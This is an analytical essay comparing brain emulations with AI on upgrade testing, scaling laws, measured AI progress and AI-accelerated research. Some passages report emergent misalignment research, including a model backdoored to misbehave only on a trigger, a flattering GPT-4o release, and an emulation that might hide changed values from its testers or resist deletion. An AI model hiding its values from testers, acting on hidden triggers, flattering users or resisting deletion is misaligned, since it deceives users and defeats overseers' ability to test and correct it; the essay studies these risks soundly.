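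How much testing would be enough? The figures that follow are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that an owner gives the same upgrade to 300 copies, places them in different jobs and surroundings, and watches each for ten subjective years. None of them goes mad or acquires alarming new values. If p is the true rate of failure and the copies fail independently, the chance of seeing no failures is:

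(1 − p)^300

This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such copies would fail within ten years.

At five times real time, ten subjective years take two calendar years, or about 17,500 hours. At $40,000 an hour, that comes to roughly $700 million a copy and $210 billion for all 300. They would occupy six million H100s for the whole two years. A stricter standard requires more copies:

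| Failure rate to rule out | Copies needed | Cost now | Cost if computing is 1,000 times cheaper | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $20 billion | $20 million | 2 years |
| 1% | about 300 | $210 billion | $210 million | 2 years |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | $2.1 trillion | $2.1 billion | 2 years |

Cheaper computing makes the trial affordable but not shorter. Giving ten emulations one year of experience each can't replace giving one emulation ten years, because a problem that takes eight years to develop won't appear in any of the ten. Only a faster emulation would shorten the trial. If the top speed is 1.5 times real time instead of five, the trial will take nearly seven years instead of two.

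Each round of upgrades would repeat the delay. Five upgrades, each tested for two years before work on the next begins, would take a decade. The owner could start the second while testing the first, but would then have to throw away both if the first turned out badly.

Short-lived workers would avoid most of this expense. If the owner deletes every copy after one subjective week, the owner only needs to know how copies behave over that week. Watching 300 copies for a subjective week would take about a day and a half of real time and cost around $400 million now, or $400,000 after a thousandfold fall in prices. So the method works well for Shulman's disposable copies, but badly for managers, scientists and others whose value comes from years of learning.

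Requiring no failures may be too strict. Out of 300 ordinary people, several would probably develop a serious mental illness within ten years, and many more would change their minds about religion, politics or what they want from life. A fairer trial would compare the upgraded copies with unaltered copies of the same person in the same conditions. Suppose 5% of the unaltered copies break down. The owner would need about 435 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an upgrade that doubled the rate to 10%. Running that trial now would cost roughly $610 billion.

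### What the tests would miss

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but they all start with the same brain. If the death of a close friend would cause one copy to fail, it might cause them all to fail. A trial in which nobody's friend dies would not reveal this weakness, however many copies took part. The owner would have to think of the dangerous situations in advance, but nobody knows what they are for a new kind of mind.

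It is especially hard to test how an upgraded emulation would behave if it had power. Some people behave well for decades and turn cruel or reckless only when nobody can stop them. To learn whether an emulation is like this, its testers would have to convince it that it had real power, even though it might be cleverer than they are. It would also know that they discard copies that fail, so it would have a strong reason to hide any change in its values. The testers could record every neuron, but they don't know how to read a motive from the recordings.

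Changes in values can also be too small to notice one at a time. Suppose the tests can only detect shifts of at least half a standard deviation in how much someone cares about strangers, and each upgrade causes a shift of 0.3. Every upgrade would pass, but after ten shifts in the same direction, the emulation would be three standard deviations from where it began. That is about the distance between an average person and someone at the 99.9th percentile. The remedy is to compare each version with the saved original instead of the previous version.

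That comparison can show that an emulation's values have changed, but not whether the change is bad. People's values change throughout their lives, and people usually think the changes are improvements. A more intelligent emulation might give up an old opinion because it had found a mistake in the reasoning. Its less intelligent original would then have to judge whether the new view came from better reasoning or from damage, perhaps without being able to follow the argument.

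Longer intervals between upgrades would help, because each improved version would have time to look for safer ways to make the next change. But this works only if everybody waits. Shulman warned that if a change raises productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values, competition could force owners to adopt it anyway. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point", though she thought it might help people build safe AI. Regulation or a monopoly might slow the upgrades down, but anyone relying on that has to explain why it wouldn't slow AI down as well.

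Most of the altered copies would also be failures, and some would be people in great distress. Restoring the original would not help them. Hanson thinks that deleting a copy made a few hours earlier is a rather small loss, since another copy has nearly the same memories. Reason's reviewer doubts even that, and expects copies to resist deletion. Hanson's argument doesn't cover a copy who has spent ten years in a trial, because nobody else has memories of those years. An owner could store failed copies until somebody learned how to treat them, which would be cheaper than running them and kinder than deleting them.

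These conditions may also attract the wrong volunteers. Anyone who agrees to a fatal scan must be unusually tolerant of risk. Of those volunteers, only those who could bear to create and discard many damaged versions of themselves would take part in the trials. Such people might not be very careful about preserving their values.

### Is AI any more stable?

Training can change an AI's character just as unexpectedly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without telling them. On a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including recommendations that AI enslave humanity. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security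 class, the malicious answers largely disappeared.

This effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, is very close to what Yudkowsky feared for brains. The researchers altered one narrow skill, and much of the model's character changed with it. They also trained a version that misbehaved only when the question contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found little wrong.

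Ordinary updates can go wrong too. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that its evaluations had looked good before the release, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It recognised the problem only after the release, despite having far more money and experience than any emulation project.

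So a critic of emulations can't simply assume that AI would be more stable. Yudkowsky expected it to be because he imagined an AI that was made of cleanly separated parts and could prove each upgrade correct before installing it. Today's models are nothing like that. Even if they were, proving that one part worked as specified wouldn't guarantee that the whole system would behave better in an unpredictable world.

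AI's practical advantage is that developers can find its mistakes quickly and often fix them easily. A developer can put a model through thousands of test conversations in an afternoon. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studying emergent misalignment found a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and they could largely reverse the misalignment by training the model on about 120 good examples. No one knows how to do anything similar to a brain. Developers also replace their models every few months, so they seldom need to know how one would behave after ten years of continuous experience.

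Emulations have a different advantage because people already understand human minds. A psychiatrist might recognise mania in an emulation within minutes, and its old friends might notice that something was wrong even sooner. The emulation could also describe how it felt, and we have better reasons to trust its description than one from a language model trained on other people's descriptions. For an unaltered emulation, this advantage might well outweigh the better tools available for AI, because a person with a thirty-year record of honesty is easier to predict than a new model.

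Each upgrade makes that record less relevant. An emulation with extra cortex, rebuilt circuits and edited motives might still sound like the person its friends knew, but it would be a different person, so their intuitions about it would be unreliable. Its owner would then have a mind about as unfamiliar as an AI, but one that would cost far more to test and could suffer if a test went wrong.

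## Does AI gain more than emulations from extra computing power?

AI built from scratch probably gains more from extra computing power. More chips can run more copies of either kind of mind, but an AI developer can also use them to train a more intelligent model. This advantage is limited because each tenfold increase in computing power improves the model less than the one before, and much of AI's progress comes from better methods instead of more chips.

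### Extendible methods

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, asked what it would take to get from a machine as intelligent as a person to one more intelligent than anybody. His argument has three steps:

1. Whoever builds a human-level machine will use an *extendible method*, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
2. People who have an extendible method will soon be able to extend it.
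3. Extending it will produce a machine more intelligent than any person.

The last two steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Some ways of producing intelligence aren't extendible. People produce human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers points out that having better sex doesn't make the children more intelligent.

He thought emulation might have the same problem. Improving a poor emulation makes it more like the person, but once the copy is accurate, better copying just produces the same person. Machine learning seemed more promising to him because a developer can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

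Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that Chalmers, in a talk, had rejected emulation as a path to superintelligence. In his paper, he says only that emulation is "not clearly" such a path. Emulations on fast hardware might design a more intelligent machine sooner than we could. Engineers might also modify the emulations, or learn enough from them to build something else. But in each case, the extra intelligence has to come from some method other than emulation itself.

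In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to his critics, Chalmers added that a method needn't be extendible forever. It only has to produce a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans, which could then look for new methods itself. This helps emulations a little, because a few successful tweaks to an emulation of the ablest person anyone can scan might be enough. But the new method the improved emulation found might well be a way of building AI from scratch.

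He also suggested that speed and numbers alone could come close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. To match this, a team of emulations of the same size would have to think roughly 160 million times faster than people, which conflicts with the limits on speed described earlier. At five times human speed, the team would need a year.

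Chalmers thought the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends. He didn't argue that more computing power makes AI more intelligent, and the sceptics' fourth premise therefore needs separate support. Most of that support comes from experiments done ten years or more after his paper.

### What ten times the computing power buys

Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known early evidence in 2020. They trained language models of many sizes to predict the next token in a text and measured the prediction error, L. Over a very wide range, the error fell as a power of the computing used in training, C:

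L is proportional to C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much.

In 2022 a team at DeepMind refined this *scaling law* by separating the number of adjustable connections in the model, N, from the number of tokens it trained on, D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The team found that developers should increase N and D in about equal proportion. Starting from DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, the formula gives:

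| Training computing | Connections | Training tokens | Error | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 10 times as much | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29% of the remaining avoidable error, so the second increase removes less than the first. These papers are old now, and other researchers who refitted DeepMind's data got somewhat different constants. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), still lists the regularity of scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value.

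Nothing similar happens to an emulation. Its owner could use ten times the computing power to run ten copies, run one somewhat faster, or model each neuron in more detail. The extra detail might make the copy more faithful, but it wouldn't make the person cleverer. A larger search for useful tweaks might improve the emulation's thinking, but nobody has a formula for how much a search ten times the size would find.

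Since 2024, AI developers have also put much more computing power into reinforcement learning and thinking time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Thinking time lets the finished model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that its new o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition rose steadily with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for either.

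The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that those increases were expensive. By his reading of OpenAI's charts, a hundred times as much thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A developer pays for training once, however many copies of the model it runs, but pays for thinking time whenever anyone uses the model. Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027 as these costs add up.

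Reinforcement learning may also have a ceiling. In 2025 a team led by researchers at Meta used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study it, and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C_mid is the amount of computing power that gives half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the gain and a hundred times gives 99%. Beyond that, more computing power adds almost nothing unless somebody finds a training recipe with a higher ceiling, which the team showed is possible.

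AI and emulations both benefit from more thinking time. A person does better with ten hours to solve a problem than with one, and an emulation's owner can buy those hours. AI's unique advantage is in training, where using more computing power once improves every copy.

### How smoothly does ability rise?

Customers pay for finished work, and a model's ability to finish a particular task can appear quite suddenly as computing power grows, even though its prediction error falls smoothly. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while a version with a thirteenth as many connections nearly always got them wrong.

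Part of the explanation is that many tasks require a series of steps to go right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes a twenty-step task with probability p^20:

| Success at each step | Success at a twenty-step task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like no progress on the task, followed by rapid progress. A developer who knows the scaling law can predict roughly how much the error will fall, but may not know which tasks the next model will be able to do. So the fourth premise is better supported as a claim about average ability over many tasks than as a claim about ability on any one task.

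Data can also run short. By DeepMind's formula, a hundred times the computing power calls for ten times the text. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because the model learns from its own attempts, but it works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding.

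Better algorithms can achieve the same results as more computing power. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. Emulations also need less computing power with better algorithms, such as those that update synapses only when a spike arrives. But this doesn't make an emulation more intelligent, whereas an AI developer can use the computing power saved for a larger training run.

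### Measuring the progress of AI

The most widely quoted measure of AI's abilities is the *time horizon* devised by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

| Model | Time horizon |
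|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

The horizon used to double about every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent doubling time at around three and a half months, which is a tenfold increase every year.

The last figure in the table is very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks can therefore hardly be used to tell whether progress is now speeding up.

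A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that the tasks are all in software, and that programmers often oversee projects lasting months. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people on them.

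Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites new data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their own staff give to AI. Of these, the tasks that AI can reliably complete are much shorter than METR's trend suggests. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts had implied.

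Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best model scored about 126 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Since 2024 the leading score has risen by around 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. The index still depends on benchmarks, so it shares their bias towards tidy tasks whose answers a program can check.

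Both measures show large gains, and they make Hanson's forecast of centuries look very poor. They are weaker evidence for the fourth premise, because they plot ability against time. Computing power, data and spending all grew over those years, and algorithms improved, so the graphs can't show how much a company would have gained from more chips alone.

### The speed explosion

Extra computing power could also help either kind of mind to produce still more computing power. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what people now call the *speed explosion*. Suppose that a team of human-level machines needs two years of work to double the speed of computers. The machines then run on the faster computers and finish the next doubling in one calendar year, the one after that in six months, and so on:

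2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In theory, speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would impose a limit, but thinks it might be far above human speed.

Emulated engineers could start such a process even if no one had improved their brains, so this is probably the best argument that emulations, too, gain ability as computing grows. Manufacturing would slow the process much sooner than physics would. Sotala mentions the time needed to build the computers, which doesn't shrink when the designers think faster. If each generation also took one calendar year to manufacture, ten doublings would take 14 years instead of just under four, and the pace would settle at about one doubling a year, which is still very fast but is ordinary exponential growth.

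The doublings may also get harder to achieve. If each one took twice as much thinking as the last, engineers who doubled in speed each time would still need two years for every doubling. Adding copies of the engineers could speed this up if the work divided well among them. An emulation's speed also depends on how quickly chips can exchange messages, so an engineer might not think much faster on new chips that only did more arithmetic.

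With AI built from scratch, each generation of designers might be both faster and better at designing. This assumes what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as capable as the original. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above the original, no matter how many generations follow.

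He thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he doubts they will set in early. Small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design, as with Alan Turing and the computer. This evidence is only suggestive, since many people about as clever as Turing designed nothing comparable.

### AI in AI research

A version of this loop is already running at AI companies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These ratings came from Anthropic's own models, so they deserve some caution.

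AI can lead a quarter of the work without making the whole company much faster. Anthropic's September system card, the safety document published with a new model, reported no sustained doubling of the pace that the company could attribute to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate of the overall speed-up as at least 1.5 times. A later card raised that to 1.7.

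METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining data on training and the test scores of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

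If the old pace is 1, the pace with AI was 1.9, and without AI it would have been about 1.2. AI therefore accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. That is a very large effect for tools that hardly existed two years earlier, but AI alone had not yet doubled the pace.

METR was also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. This complicates the sceptics' fourth premise, because the recent gain seems to come mainly from AI doing research, not from larger training runs. But the AIs doing the research also run on chips, so a company with more chips can run more of them.

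The evidence has serious weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The acceleration is also much harder to see in public models alone.

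Anthropic staff reported far larger gains. In informal polls, those using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Still, the two figures could both be roughly right. By Amdahl's law, making about half of the work 12 times faster would make all of it together only 1.9 times faster, because the other half would take as long as before.

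A separate METR experiment suggests how hard that other half may be. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced entry in the NanoGPT speedrun. The best two cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5%. Volunteers on the project put in roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% reduction, and METR estimated that the AI models were better value than people only for budgets below $3,300 at most. These models were older than the ones Anthropic now uses internally, and the volunteers had already found the easy improvements.

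On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has seen from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next year, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. METR's forecast is more optimistic than Ord's, and 2027 should provide a fair test of both.

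### Emulations with AI tools

Emulated researchers could use AI tools to write their code and run their experiments, as Anthropic's researchers do, so every improvement in AI would make them more productive. In that sense, emulations would also gain ability as computing power grew.

Emulations might even be unusually valuable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People still make those contributions, and they work at human speed. Suppose that, without AI, half of research time goes to work that AI can do 12 times faster and half goes to human judgement. Using AI would then make research about 1.8 times faster overall. If emulations also did the human half at five times human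 speed, research would be about 7 times faster than without AI. But if half of the human share is spent waiting for experiments to finish, which faster thinking can't shorten, the figure falls to about 2.9.

An emulation working alongside AI gains from extra computing power mostly because the AI does. The emulated person judges which ideas are worth testing and when a result is wrong, and that contribution stays about the same from year to year. As AI gets faster at everything else, human judgement takes up a larger share of the time the work takes, so speeding it up becomes more valuable. Once an AI model can supply that judgement too, a company would have little reason to pay for the emulation.

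## Could emulations still compete if AI comes first?

Emulations that arrived after human-level AI probably wouldn't compete with it for ordinary work, because each hour of their thinking would cost far more. They could still matter if advanced AI built them quickly, if governments halted AI development, or if AI stopped improving before it could do everything people do. Some people might also want an emulation of a particular person, whatever it cost.

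### How quickly could AI build an emulation?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers what would happen if extremely capable AI arrived tomorrow and set out to emulate a person. The AI could trace neurons in the images almost for free, and it would design better experiments than we can. But it would still have to wait for cells to grow and for chemicals to soak into tissue:

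| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing on mice | 2–4 months | Someone has to scan at least one mouse, run its emulation and compare their behaviour |
| Scanning a person | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however many machines are available |

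These steps mostly have to happen in order. A mouse emulation with the wrong update rules proves little, and nobody should destroy a person's brain before the method has worked on a mouse. The memo estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time, but says it could easily exceed a year. Its ranges for the steps add up to 7 to 20 months, so finishing in six would require some steps to overlap. It would also take roughly $10 billion of equipment. For example, imaging a human brain in three months instead of a year would take about 64,000 microscopes instead of 16,000.

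The author doubts that even an AI much cleverer than we are could invent a better scanner, because it would have to read petabytes of detail spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and no known signal could carry that much out of a living head without damaging it. X-rays can already image preserved tissue without slicing it, but only in pieces tens of microns across, and at the current speed a human brain would take millions of years. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, summarises a more hopeful talk in which Logan Collins suggested expanding the brain before imaging it. A single X-ray beam at a large accelerator might then image the whole brain in about a year, although getting images sharp enough for tracing could take longer.

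A faster scanner wouldn't help much. Even if scanning a person took no time, the other two steps would still take 5 to 16 months. The AI could save more time by deriving the update rules from molecular simulations, but it would probably need at least one batch of real neurons to check them.

If anything, the estimate looks too short. A few months of watching emulated mice might show that they move, eat and learn normally, but not that an emulated person will stay sane for ten years. The author himself says that long-term behaviour is particularly hard to check, and that a cautious team might want to test other species, such as monkeys, before scanning a person. So a year is a reasonable guess for how long AI would need to get a human emulation running, but it is too soon for anyone to rely on one.

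AI can also improve a lot in a year. The length of software tasks that leading models can complete has recently been growing about tenfold each year, so the first emulation would probably have to compete with much better AI than the AI that began building it.

Some people at the Oxfordshire meeting hoped to avoid this problem by finishing first. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a person within five years, and thought that scanning every synapse might take a year and cost less than $100 million. David Dalrymple presented a plan that assumed AI was ten years away and combined expansion microscopy with experiments on human brain slices and organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about this plan, the organiser called it "huge if true". More than three years later, nobody has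 mapped even a mouse's brain, so McIntyre's date looks very unlikely.

### The safety case

Many people who want to speed up emulation are worried about AI. Foresight Institute describes emulation as a way to produce software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". By 2023 many people expected dangerous AI much sooner than they once had. Lisa Thiergart, one of the speakers, had cut her estimate from ten years to five. The participants therefore asked whether a determined effort could produce emulations sooner, so that trustworthy digital minds would exist by the time dangerous AI arrived. Emulations might supervise AI systems, give developers more human feedback for training them, and help work out how to make AI safe.

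The institute thought this could work only if AI didn't arrive extremely soon, if more effort would speed up emulation, and if the hurry didn't create dangers of its own. The meeting's direct contribution to the effort was three small grants, of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

An older argument for emulation was that it served as a hedge. Unless someone was more than 90% sure that AI would come first, it was worth asking how much difference extra money for emulation would make. Tyler replied that he was that sure. His confidence looks better justified now than it did then, so emulation is less valuable as a hedge.

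*Embracing competitive developments* (Koene 2011), by Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has worked on emulation for many years, starts from the claim that natural selection operates everywhere and at every scale, so the minds that last will be those with consistent motives directed at survival. Koene argues for "substrate-independent minds", which can run on more than one kind of hardware, and sees emulation as a way to create them. His argument gives people a reason to want to become digital, but it doesn't show that they would do well afterwards. If competition favours whichever mind gets the most work out of a chip, an emulation would lose to AI running on the same chip.

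Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has similar hopes. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) says that an uploaded person could "keep up with AI" because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, and would be aligned because they would have kept their own values, memories and relationships. But an emulation wouldn't speed up by the same factor, and might run at five times human speed at best. Andregg also wants to discover the algorithms of intelligence that evolution produced. Opponents of emulation research fear that these algorithms would speed up AI, so discovering them may make it harder for uploaded people to keep up.

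Schons began studying emulation for much the same reason. He hoped that putting human thought and behaviour directly into AI models would make them act more in line with our values. In his Asimov Press essay, he says he is now "less certain" of this because AI is developing so quickly. He still thinks emulation is worth pursuing, but mainly as a scientific tool.

### Would a copied person be easier to trust?

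Even some opponents of emulation research think a finished emulation could do a great deal of good. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated person might make themselves more intelligent and then somehow stop AI from killing everyone. It opposes the research because unfinished projects might help AI development.

The 2026 memo also disputes the benefits, arguing that there is no good reason to trust an emulated person more than an AI. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than anyone can see inside a brain, and they put far more effort into designing and testing it. An inaccurate emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy of a decent person would face situations no decent person has faced, such as meeting a thousand copies of herself or having authority over machines that think faster than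 she does.

He is right about the circumstances, but he probably makes AI sound too reassuring. OpenAI could see inside its models and still released one that flattered its users. Even so, a person's long record of honesty in ordinary work is weak evidence of how their emulation would behave when supervising powerful AI during a crisis, which is the job most of the safety case is about.

A trustworthy emulation wouldn't necessarily make AI safer, either. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one participant points out that people with enhanced intelligence would do better research both on AI safety and on making AI more powerful. The same would be true of emulated researchers, and an AI company would have a strong incentive to hire them to make its AI more powerful.

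Researchers might also study emulations to learn about human values and build AI that shares them. This would take far fewer emulations than supervising AI would, so the cost of running them would matter less. But people's values differ, and a representative sample might require scanning many people, which would kill them. The memo points out that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from our writing, and that researchers can interview living people without harming them.

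A map of the brain's connections, called a connectome, might be enough for this purpose. The same commenter believes that our basic social drives, such as compassion, come from a few thousand small groups of neurons outside the cortex. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at the present rate it would take centuries to characterise them all. A connectome could show them which groups to study first. If that worked, AI developers could learn what they wanted to know about human kindness long before anyone emulated a person.

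### Raising a trusted person to superhuman ability

A more ambitious plan begins with a faithful emulation of someone widely trusted. Engineers make a small improvement, test it thoroughly, and let the improved emulation help choose the next improvement. They repeat this until the emulation is far more intelligent than any human, or can design safe AI from scratch.

The plan might fail less badly than an attempt to design a superhuman AI directly. An AI with the wrong goals might have no use for people. An emulation that lost some of its original values would probably keep others, so the world it made might be disappointing but still have some value. However, people are capable of cruelty and spite, and a very powerful mind that kept those traits could cause something worse than human extinction.

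The memo objects that the plan needs everyone else to wait, even though AI built from scratch would be better than the emulation and easier to improve. Each upgrade needs years of testing, so the plan could take a decade, and it is hard to imagine rival companies leaving their best systems alone for that long just because somebody else had a safer method. Stopping after one upgrade would shorten the wait to two years, but the resulting emulation might not be clever enough to help.

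He also doubts that a human brain is the right place to start, because engineers would find it harder to interpret the effects of such large changes to a brain than to a system they had designed. This second objection is weaker than the first, because today's language models are also very hard to interpret. But the first alone rules out the plan unless something forces AI developers to stop.

### What if governments halted AI?

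The case for spending money on emulation now is strongest if governments see that further AI development is dangerous and agree to halt it, while allowing people to use existing AI to build emulations. The halt would have to last until the emulations were ready. The memo includes a simple model of how much early research would help.

Suppose that the halt collapses at a constant monthly rate, h. With the help of early research, building an emulation takes T months, and without it the work would take Δ months longer. The research makes a difference only if the halt lasts for the first T months and then collapses within the next Δ:

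gain = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ))

When Δ is small, this is very nearly hΔ × e^(−hT), which is largest when h = 1/T. In other words, early research is most useful when the halt lasts about as long, on average, as the emulation takes to build. If T is 12 months and the research saves 0.3 months, the gain is at most:

0.3 / (e × 12) ≈ 0.9%

So finishing nine days sooner would raise the chance of finishing in time by less than one percentage point. The benefit is smaller if the halt is much less stable, because it will probably collapse before the emulations are ready anyway, or if it is very stable, because the emulations will probably be finished in time anyway.

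| Average length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months | Gain from saving 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9 points | 23 points |
| 17 months | 50% | 0.9 points | 25 points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 points | 15 points |

The last column shows the gain if early research saves a whole year, cutting the work from 24 months to 12. The gain peaks at 25 points, when the halt has an even chance of lasting 12 months. The shortcut formula would give 37 points, but it works only for small savings. The model is therefore a good argument against spending money to save nine days, but not against research that could save a year.

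The author guesses that spending $100 million on early research would save about 0.3 months, because advanced AI would soon redo most of what people had done before it. He expects the whole field to save only three months even if it had twenty years and $3 billion. The most promising way to save more time would be to solve the update rules early, since they take up to a year in his timetable. But he thinks that almost nobody is working seriously on them, and that it may be impossible to make much progress without AI already close to human level.

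To find out what $100 million would achieve overall, he multiplies several more guesses:

- a 0.3% better chance of finishing in time, because the halt probably won't have the ideal length
- a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all
- a 10% chance that, if they were, world politics would permit a halt
- a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time

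This reduces the risk by three in a million. If either of the two 10% chances were really 50%, the reduction would be five times as large. In the best case for each, saving a year would be worth about 27 times as much as saving 0.3 months, so it would be better value if it cost less than about $2.7 billion.

The model overstates the gain from saving time in one respect, because it assumes that the work ends with the first emulation. If the emulations then need two years of testing and work before they make anyone safer, T becomes 36 months, and the maximum gain from saving 0.3 months falls from 0.9 to 0.3 points.

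It also assumes that AI can already do most of the work when the halt begins. If governments acted earlier, people would have to build emulations at closer to human speed. If the halt lasted ten years on average, a twenty-year project would have only a 14% chance of finishing before it ended.

An agreement that stopped AI but allowed emulation would be awkward to enforce. An emulation running on 20,000 chips would look much like an AI project from the outside, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody was using the chips to train a model. Emulation research could also produce ideas for brain-inspired AI, which somebody could use once the halt was over.

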